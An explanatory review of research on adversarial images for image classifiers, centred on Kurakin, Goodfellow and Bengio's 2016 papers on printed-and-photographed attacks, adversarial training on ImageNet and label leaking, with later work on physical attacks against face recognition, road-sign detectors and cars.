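# Samy Bengio's research on adversarial examples with Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow

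## Adversarial images and how they are made

In 2016 Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio wrote two papers on adversarial images, which are pictures altered on purpose to make an image-recognition model err. The first, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, went online in July and appeared in the workshop track of the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Its main experiment tested whether adversarial images still fool a model after being printed and photographed. The second, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, went online in November and appeared in the main track of the same conference. It describes an attempt to train a large model to resist such images. Kurakin and Bengio worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and Goodfellow worked at OpenAI. They did not state who did which part of the work, so all three share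 credit for the results. Bengio moved from Google to Apple in 2021, according to Reuters' *Apple hires ex-Google AI scientist who resigned after colleagues' firings* (2021).

An adversarial image is one type of "adversarial example", a term that covers inputs of any kind. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a written version of a conference lecture, Goodfellow recalls coining the term while helping to write an earlier paper on the subject. Goodfellow now defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker intends to make a model err, whether or not the model does. The two 2016 papers use the term the same way. If only successful attempts counted, a model's error rate on adversarial images would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare attacks or models.

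### The model under attack

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked Inception v3, a neural network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, the dataset used in a yearly recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the contest had drawn more than fifty institutions. *Multi-path Convolutional Neural Networks for Complex Image Classification* (2015) lists 1,000 classes for its classification task, with 1.27 million images for training and 50,000 validation images for testing. Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, which is how often the model's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right label is among its first five guesses. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who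 designed Inception v3, reported in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) that its first guess was wrong on 21.2% of images and all five guesses were wrong on 5.6%, the best published result at the time.

The network reads an image of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so 268,203 numbers go in and 1,000 probabilities come out. In between sit about 23.8 million parameters, by the layer-by-layer count in *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis. Training sets these parameters by means of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an image $X$ with true label $y$. For Inception v3 it is essentially

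$$J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X),$$

which is near zero when the model gives the true label a probability near one, and large when it gives that label almost none. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each parameter, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it.

The same calculation works for the pixels. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and compute $\nabla_X J$, which contains one number for each of the picture's 268,203 pixel values. Each number gives the effect on the loss of slightly increasing that value. Training uses a gradient to adjust the model's parameters, but the attacks below use this one to change the picture so that the model misclassifies it.

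An attacker could replace the picture altogether, so to keep the task well defined, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio allowed each pixel value to change by at most ε on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If ε is small enough, a picture of a husky still shows a husky, so a researcher can reuse the label of the clean (unaltered) image without having a person check the new one. Goodfellow describes this setup as a toy game for basic research, not a model of real-world security, where attackers have no reason to stay within ε.

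### What researchers knew by 2016

Attacks that follow a gradient predate both papers by three years. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that sort harmless PDF files from malicious ones. Their method starts from a malicious file and changes it step by step in the direction that most lowers the classifier's "malicious" score, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions almost always fooled a linear classifier, which adds up weighted keyword counts. The researchers also altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier classified it as a "7", although it looked only faintly like a 7.

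The neural networks in that study seemed much harder to evade. For most malicious files the gradient was close to zero, and the attack stalled after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the attack made progress again. A network can therefore seem robust when its gradient is just too small to guide the attack.

They also varied what the attacker knows. One attacker had the trained classifier. Another knew the classifier's type and the features it used, but not its parameters or training data. This attacker had to train a substitute on 100 samples, labelled by querying the target, and attack the substitute, but did only slightly worse. Researchers now call an attack with full knowledge of the model a white-box attack, and one without access to its parameters a black-box attack, though Goodfellow warns that authors use "black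 box" for quite different amounts of access.

The work that gave adversarial examples their name came out later in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ assign an image $x$ to a label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

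No practical method solves this exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine. It worked on every image they tried. They showed a set of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet network, labelled "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

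Such changes reduce a network's accuracy far more than random noise does. On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

The 2013 paper also contains the first measurements of transfer, the tendency of adversarial images made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial images made for the first network caused an error rate of only 5.9% on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes by roughly half, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the larger size still caused under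 3%. The two networks shared no training images, so the weakness could not be specific to one training set. Transfer also means that an attacker may be able to fool a model with images made for a substitute they built themselves.

### One gradient, one step

L-BFGS is slow, because it has to solve an optimisation problem for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a formula that needs a single gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

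$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big).$$

The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to its direction, +1 or −1, so almost every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near $X$. If $g$ is the gradient, a change $\eta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i \eta_i g_i$. If each $\eta_i$ must stay between −ε and ε, this sum is largest when every $\eta_i$ is ε times the sign of $g_i$, and it then equals $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$.

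Goodfellow and colleagues meant the method to support their explanation of adversarial examples. They argued that these examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear models, not because the networks are strongly nonlinear, as others had suspected. In a linear model with many inputs, small changes can add up to a large effect. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If it has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

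A hypothetical linear model with as many inputs as Inception v3 (268,203) shows how small changes can add up. Every weight in the model has a magnitude of 0.001, and every input changes by ε = 2, less than 1% of the pixel range. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 2 × 0.001 × 268,203, or about 536. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by 2 × 0.001 × √268,203, or about 1, even though each pixel changes by the same amount. This is why a network can tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

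In experiments with FGSM, a change no bigger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image file was enough to make GoogLeNet, an ancestor of Inception v3, classify a photograph differently. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

The linear view also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of a change matters more than its exact endpoint, and if models trained for the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that causes errors in one model should cause them in another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing different models' mistakes. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both erred on the same adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A much less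 linear type of model agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer but not all of it.

The linearity explanation has been challenged. Many networks are built from pieces that are each exactly linear, so one can count how many pieces a straight path through the input space crosses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports these counts for paths between clean images and their FGSM versions. The paths crossed many pieces, and tended to cross more than paths in random directions did. The paper takes this as falsifying the assumption of linearity around an image. That seems too strong if applied to the whole argument, since a path can cross many pieces whose slopes differ only a little. But it does count against the literal claim that the network is linear over the distance an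 attack covers. If the slope changes along the way, the gradient from the starting point becomes less accurate, and an attacker should gain by computing it again.

### Many small steps

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* introduced two attacks that do this. The basic iterative method applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step α:

$$X_0 = X, \qquad X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{ X_N + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{true})) \big\}.$$

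After each step, the clipping operation keeps every pixel value within ε of its value in the clean image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio set α to 1, so a pixel value changes by one unit at a time, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. A pixel value needs ε steps to move the full permitted distance, so the rule leaves a few spare steps for changes of direction while limiting computation.

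Both FGSM and the basic iterative method push the image away from its true label and leave open where it ends up. With ten digits that hardly matters. ImageNet, though, has many classes that are close relatives, and an attack of this kind may achieve no more than swapping one breed of sled dog for another. The authors wanted more serious mistakes, so their other attack picks a destination. It looks up the class that the model considers least probable for the clean image, $y_{LL}$, and moves towards it:

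$$X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{ X_N - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{LL})) \big\}.$$

The minus sign appears because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the wrong label. In a well-trained classifier, the least likely class is usually unrelated to the object in the picture. The attack never uses the true label, which became important when Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained a model on the one-step version.

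### The test on 50,000 images

Before printing any images, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested the attacks digitally. They altered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using full knowledge of Inception v3's parameters, and fed them directly to the model. FGSM cut top-1 accuracy by half even at the smallest ε they tried, but increasing ε helped it little. In the second paper, Kurakin and colleagues report a top-1 error rate of 63% to 69% for FGSM at ε between 2 and 32. The least-likely-class attack made the model misclassify most images while ε was still small.

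The second paper gives exact figures for both iterative attacks on an Inception v3 model with only ordinary training, again using the validation images.

| Attack | Score | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | top-1 | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | top-5 | 94.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Least-likely-class, iterative | top-1 | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
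| Least-likely-class, iterative | top-5 | 94.1% | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

The basic iterative method caused most of its misclassifications by ε = 2 and then levelled off, leaving about a quarter of the images correctly classified. The least-likely-class attack kept improving as ε grew, until almost no images were classified correctly. It was less effective than the basic method only on top-5 accuracy at ε = 2, perhaps because two or three steps are too few to move an image to a very different class.

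That strength held only against the network whose gradients the attacker had used. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial images at ε = 16 for one Inception v3, kept those that fooled it, and tested them on a second Inception v3 that differed only in its random starting parameters and the order of its training images. The second network was fooled by 56% of the FGSM images, 46% of those from the basic iterative method, and 13% of those from the least-likely-class attack. An attacker without access to the target would therefore do better with FGSM, the crudest of the three methods. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks may overfit to the parameters of one network.

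## Printed and photographed images, 2016, and physical attacks since

In the tests on the validation images, the attacker could feed altered pixel values straight into the network, which few real attackers can do. A robot or a phone takes its own pictures, so an attacker can change only what is in front of the camera. If the attacker uses a printed image, the printer shifts the colours, the lens blurs fine detail and the sensor adds noise. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* measured how often adversarial images were still misclassified after being printed and photographed.

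### The photograph experiment

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed clean images and their adversarial versions on an office printer at 600 dots per inch. Each sheet carried QR codes, which a program used to find the pictures in a photo, crop them and warp them back into squares of the original size. The researchers photographed the sheets with a hand-held Nexus 5X phone in normal indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page. They let the angle, distance and lighting vary a little between photos, but did not look for difficult conditions. Inception v3 then classified the cropped photos.

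For each attack and each ε, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran the test on two sets of 102 images. One set was chosen at random, and the other, the "prefiltered" set, included only images on which the attack had clearly worked before printing. Inception v3 had to classify the clean file correctly, and the correct label had to be missing from its top five predictions for the adversarial file. Its top prediction also had to have at least 80% confidence. A real attacker who can test images on a computer first would probably make a similar selection.

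To measure how many successful attacks the camera undid, the authors defined the destruction rate:

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X^k, y^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}\,C(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k)}{\sum_k C(X^k, y^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}}$$

Here $C(X, y)$ is 1 if the model assigns image $X$ its true label $y$ and 0 if it does not, the bar swaps 0 and 1, and $T$ is the transformation, in this case printing and photographing. The denominator is the number of images that the model classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when altered by the attack. The numerator is the number of those that it classifies correctly again after the transformation. If an attack fools the model on 48 images, and the model classifies 6 of the 48 correctly from the photos, the destruction rate is 6/48, or 12.5%. The model still misclassifies the other 42.

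The table gives the destruction rate and top-1 accuracy for the random images at ε = 16. "Files" are images fed directly to the network.

| Attack | Clean photos | Adversarial files | Adversarial photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely-class, iterative | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

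FGSM reduced the network's accuracy about as much on photographed prints as on the digital files, because photographing the prints undid one in eight of its successes but also caused new errors on other images. Under the least-likely-class attack, the network's accuracy was 1% on the files and 60% on the photographed prints.

With only 102 images per condition, the 36.4% figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percentage points. Accuracy on the clean photos ranged from 71.1% to 79.8% even without an attack, which gives a sense of how much the samples varied. Still, the gap between destruction rates of 12.5% and 72.2% is far too wide to be due to chance.

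The destruction rate also depended on the size of the change. For FGSM, it rose to 61.1% at ε = 2, where the change is very hard to see.

### Why the strongest attack survived worst

The iterative attacks take many small steps, so they can adjust pixel values to one another until a particular combination fools the network. FGSM takes only one step and cannot do this. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio suggest that these adjustments are too subtle to survive a camera. The transfer results fit this explanation, since the least-likely-class images also fooled a second network least often. In both cases, an attack closely fitted to one situation did badly when the situation changed.

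Prefiltering the images to keep those on which the attack had worked with high confidence lowered the destruction rate for FGSM from 12.5% to 5.1%, but raised it from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. The increases were unexpected because this selection should favour the attacker. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio explain that an iterative attack often reaches very high confidence through fine adjustments that a camera destroys, so selecting for confidence would select the most fragile images.

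Every prefiltered image meets the conditions in the denominator, so the destruction rate for this set equals the accuracy on the adversarial photos. An attacker who used FGSM at ε = 16 and chose the pictures in advance could therefore expect about 19 out of 20 photos to fool the network. This figure is much more worrying than the one for random images and probably more relevant, though it still depends on full knowledge of the model and a camera held straight.

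### Simulated transformations and a phone app

A photograph combines several kinds of distortion. To test them separately, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made adversarial versions of 1,000 validation images at ε = 16 and applied one digital transformation at a time. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the successes of FGSM and the basic iterative method, and less than 20% of those of the least-likely-class attack. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression undid more, and for the iterative attacks the share could reach 80% to 90%. None of the transformations undid every attack, and FGSM was again the most robust of the three methods.

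The two groups probably differ because brightening an image shifts all its pixel values together, which largely preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels, while blurring averages neighbouring pixels and removes fine patterns.

All these tests used the same network to make the images and to classify them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio also tried a black-box attack on the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source phone app that ran a different classifier. The app labelled a printed photo of a washing machine "washer" but mislabelled adversarial prints of the same photo. They showed the app several such images but gave no success rate, so the demonstration establishes only that an attack can still work when a different model classifies the image through a camera.

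Press coverage overstated the results. Popular Science's *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things* reported that 97% of the time the algorithm could not get the right answer even within five guesses. The paper's tables contain no such figure. For FGSM at ε = 16, top-5 accuracy on photos of random adversarial images was 67.7%, so the right label was missing from the top five guesses about a third of the time. Goodfellow told the magazine that an attacker might write a cheque that looks like $100 to a person but reads as $1,000 to a cash machine, though he did not know of anyone who had used such an attack. A few months later, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) described adversarial examples as a concrete AI safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term.

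### Glasses that fool face recognition

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had imagined an attacker with very subtle markings on their face. *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"*, a September 2016 blog post, explained that dramatic makeup might also fool a face-recognition system, but people nearby would probably notice it.

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, presented in October 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues doubted that faint markings over a whole face could work. On a computer, such changes fooled a face-recognition network every time and altered each pixel value by only 1.7 on average. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, over ten times as much. This is consistent with the photograph experiment, in which FGSM did well at ε = 16 and much worse at ε = 2.

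They put the changes on eyeglass frames instead, where a bold pattern can look like a fashion choice. Three of the authors wore printed frames, which cost about $0.22 a pair to print, and posed for 30 to 50 photos per session in a room without outside windows. They attacked two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The networks identified all three correctly in every photo taken without the frames.

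The wearers avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of photos, depending on the person and the network. Impersonating a specific person was harder. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of photos, but two of the six impersonations worked in only about 16%. Success rates also fell when the researchers accepted only high-confidence matches, dropping to 48% for the Jovovich impersonation.

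The glasses were more conspicuous than the 2016 prints, but they had to work on a live person who moved slightly between photos. Sharif and colleagues therefore designed each pair to work across many photos of the wearer. The attacks in the photograph experiment used one image each, with no allowance for the camera.

### The dispute over distance and angle

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that attacks on stop signs would fail against a moving car, because its camera views the sign from many distances and angles. They tested YOLO, a detector that locates objects in a scene as well as naming them. They attacked images of stop signs with FGSM, the basic iterative method and L-BFGS, then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They made large changes to the images, setting ε to 51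 for FGSM, over three times the largest value in the photograph experiment.

At 0.5 metres the iterative attack worked fairly well. The detector found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of the altered ones, and the destruction rate was 32%. At 1.5 metres the detector found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, and the destruction rate was 86%. Lu and colleagues also printed larger signs, though still smaller than real ones. They fixed these one at a time to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the others. The researchers reasoned that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over many frames. They wrote that adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make images that worked from most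 viewpoints.

The evidence for this was weaker than the title suggested. At 1.5 metres the detector also missed most clean signs, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. Greater distance did not always weaken attacks either. When the researchers attacked a traffic-sign classifier with FGSM, the destruction rate was 70% at 0.5 metres and 22% at 1.5 metres, probably because FGSM produced coarser patterns that were still visible from further away. They also acknowledged that much of their attack on the detector was aimed at irrelevant outputs. Goodfellow told Quartz, in *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector.

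More importantly, none of these attacks was designed to allow for movement. Five days later, OpenAI produced one that was. In *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), Anish Athalye first confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Enlarging one by a factor of 1.002 made Inception v3 recognise a cat again instead of a desktop computer. Athalye then made an image of the cat that fooled the network across a range of sizes and rotations.

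*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) gave the full account. Instead of seeking a change that fools the model on one exact image, as in an ordinary attack, the researchers sought one that works on average over many randomly chosen views of the image. Adjustments that help from only one viewpoint therefore bring little benefit. They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with 1,000 random transformations each, including rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes of size and added noise. On average, Inception v3 gave the wrong label that the attackers had chosen in 96.4% of cases. This test was stricter than the photograph experiment, which counted any wrong label as a success.

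They also 3D-printed two objects with altered surfaces and took 100 photos of each from many sides.

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Unaltered prints of the same objects got the right label every time. Lu and colleagues had asked whether an object could fool a network from most viewpoints, and these results showed that it could. But an attack needs a larger change to cover a wider range of views, and some of the altered images were visibly different from the originals.

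In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, without trying to make the change invisible. A road-sign classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of laboratory photos and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

That attack also fooled a classifier, and the sceptics replied that it did not settle whether detectors could be fooled. In a second paper, Lu's group found that the leading detectors still recognised the stickered signs, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). But by December 2017 three of the same researchers had changed their position. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) built physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, although the changes had to be large. David Forsyth, a co-author of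 the original sceptical paper, had already told Quartz that the paper's correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

### Tests on cars and other working systems

Almost all of this work attacked models that the researchers could inspect. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large-scale test on cars that people can buy. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. The cars' software is secret, so they designed the stickers to fool two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 towards stop signs and 25 mph signs in an empty rooftop car park, at 5 mph in bright sun.

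The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transferring the attacks between research models. One of the two successes used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, even though it had the lowest transfer rate of the three in those papers, at 18.9%. So an attack's poor results on research models do not guarantee that a commercial product is safe from it.

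Wang and colleagues think that memory explains part of the gap. In three of the four cars, a sign seen for one second stayed in the system's memory until the car had passed the spot, even if the researchers had hidden the sign for a full minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, it succeeds 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Even the stickers that fooled a classifier in 84.8% of video frames would leave about one frame in seven in which the car might register the sign. Memory is therefore a greater obstacle to an attack than majority voting, since a single correct detection can be enough.

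Memory helps the attacker, though, when the aim is to make the car detect a sign that is not there. One false detection is enough, so an attack with a 10% chance of causing one at each of ten moments would succeed 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues analysed such attacks mathematically but did not try them on the cars.

Memory also cannot be the whole explanation for the attacks' failures. Of the two cars that could recognise stop signs, the stickers fooled the one with this kind of memory, while the one without it resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably matter at least as much, and an attacker who obtained a car's actual software might do considerably better.

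Research models remain easy to fool. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of models, using camouflage on a 1:18 scale model of a car. Such rates are a poor guide to how an attack would affect a complete vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier attacks that made a detector miss over 70% of objects but had no effect on the full driving system, which also tracks objects and plans its route. The same paper also cites a successful attack, in which patterns on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

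Some recent attempts have moved beyond signs. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (August 2026) described an effort to confuse Flock surveillance cameras, which are already in use. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reported that plain black-and-white stripes can interfere with the software that vehicles and robots use to judge distance. The researchers warn that a vehicle could misjudge its distance from an obstacle and swerve or hit it.

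## Adversarial training on ImageNet and label leaking, 2016–2017

An obvious defence against such attacks is to include adversarial images in the training data, each with its correct label. Researchers call this adversarial training, and before late 2016 they had tried it only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The adversarial images have to suit the network in its current state, so the training program must keep making new ones as the parameters change. At first the main obstacle was the computation this required. L-BFGS was too slow, but FGSM was fast enough to make adversarial training practical.

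In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on clean MNIST digits and adversarial ones made with FGSM, giving the two equal weight. The error rate on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving an error rate of at least 86%. Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on clean digits, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. It was unclear whether these results would carry over to ImageNet, which has much larger images and 1,000 classes.

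### The training algorithm

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on batches of 32 images. Each training step had four parts:

1. Read 32 clean images and their labels.
2. Make adversarial versions of 16 of them, using the network's current parameters and a random ε for each image.
3. Replace those 16 clean images with their adversarial versions, and keep the other 16 clean.
4. Update the parameters once, using the mixed batch.

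Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network according to their average and spread across the batch. Earlier adversarial training had used networks without it. Kurakin and colleagues found that each batch needed to contain both clean and adversarial images, probably because the network would have rescaled the two kinds differently if they were in separate batches.

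The loss for a batch of $m$ images, $k$ of them adversarial, is

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(X_i \mid y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} L(X_i^{adv} \mid y_i)\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss on one image and λ sets the weight of an adversarial image relative to a clean one. With $m$ = 32, $k$ = 16 and λ = 0.3, the clean images have a total weight of 16 and the adversarial images 0.3 × 16 = 4.8. The adversarial images therefore make up 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total.

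Even four adversarial images per batch, which carry about 4% of the weight at the same λ, raised accuracy on adversarial images at ε = 16 from 29.7% with ordinary training to 65.8%. Sixteen per batch raised it to 75.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Making all 32 adversarial added only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by a further 1.3 points.

When Kurakin and colleagues kept ε fixed during training, the network became robust only to perturbations of that size, so they drew ε at random from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16. About 70% of the adversarial images had an ε below 8.

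Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained the network on 50 machines, each with its own batch of 32 images, so each step used 1,600 images. Training took about 150,000 steps, or roughly 190 passes through the ImageNet training set. The first 10,000 steps used only clean images, which let the researchers start many experiments from the same partly trained network.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio compared several one-step attacks for use in training. The best were the one-step least-likely-class attack, which they used for their main results, and a variant that aims at a random class. As on MNIST, random noise could not replace adversarial examples in training. Networks trained on noise did slightly worse against FGSM than a network trained without it.

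### Success against one-step attacks, failure against iterative ones

The table shows top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images after ordinary training and after adversarial training with the one-step least-likely-class attack.

| Attack at test time | Ordinary, ε = 2 | Adversarial, ε = 2 | Ordinary, ε = 16 | Adversarial, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class, one step | 30.8% | 73.5% | 29.5% | 73.9% |
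| Least-likely-class, iterative | 23.3% | 29.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | 31.4% | 30.0% | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against the one-step attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. Training on this attack also made the network more robust to every other one-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues tried.

Adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images, whereas it had improved accuracy on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, meaning that it limits how closely a network can fit its training data. This helps when a network has nearly memorised a small dataset. ImageNet networks still make many errors on their own training images, so restricting them further can do more harm than good.

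Adversarial training gave almost no protection against the iterative least-likely-class attack. At ε = 16, accuracy was 1.5% with adversarial training and 0.7% without it. The basic iterative method was slightly more effective against the adversarially trained network than against the ordinary one. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could therefore defeat the defence by taking 20 small steps instead of one large one, while keeping the same limit on the change to each pixel. Later researchers attributed the network's resistance to single-step attacks to gradient masking.

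Changing the activation function, which the network applies to each unit's output, helped a little. One function that shrinks large outputs raised accuracy against the iterative least-likely-class attack at ε = 4 from 8.0% to 25.8%. But accuracy at ε = 16 reached only 2.4%, and accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks. This took a lot of computation, since such an attack needs 20 gradients per image at ε = 16. The network did not become robust, and its clean accuracy dropped significantly. They thought a much larger network might be necessary.

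Mądry, Makelov and colleagues soon got training on iterative attacks to work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack at ε = 8. Very small networks trained against a strong iterative attack ended up predicting the same class for every image, which supports the guess about network size. However, success on the small images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 did not show that the approach would work on ImageNet.

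### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network was more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, even though an attack should lower accuracy. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and between 86.2% and 88.7% of adversarial ones, depending on ε. When they used the one-step least-likely-class attack for both, accuracy fell as expected, from 77.3% on clean images to between 72.0% and 73.4% on adversarial ones.

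They called the effect label leaking. By their definition, the label of an image has leaked if the network meets two conditions:

- it correctly classifies an adversarial version made with the true label;
- it misclassifies a corresponding adversarial version made without the true label.

They attribute the effect to FGSM's use of the true label to compute its gradient, which makes the pattern of pixel changes depend on the label as well as the picture. Because FGSM changes the image in one simple, predictable step, a network that sees many such patterns in training can learn to infer the label from them. At test time, the attack then adds a clue to the correct answer. The effect disappeared with attacks that do not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied.

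Label leaking had gone unnoticed in earlier work because it was rare there. Kurakin and colleagues went back to the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, at ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack caused far more errors than that, so the network was still less accurate on adversarial digits than on clean ones.

A researcher who tests a defence with FGSM alone could mistake label leaking for robustness. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against evaluating networks with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label. They suggested replacing the true label with the network's top predicted label, or choosing a change to the image that moves the network's predicted probabilities as far as possible from those for the clean image.

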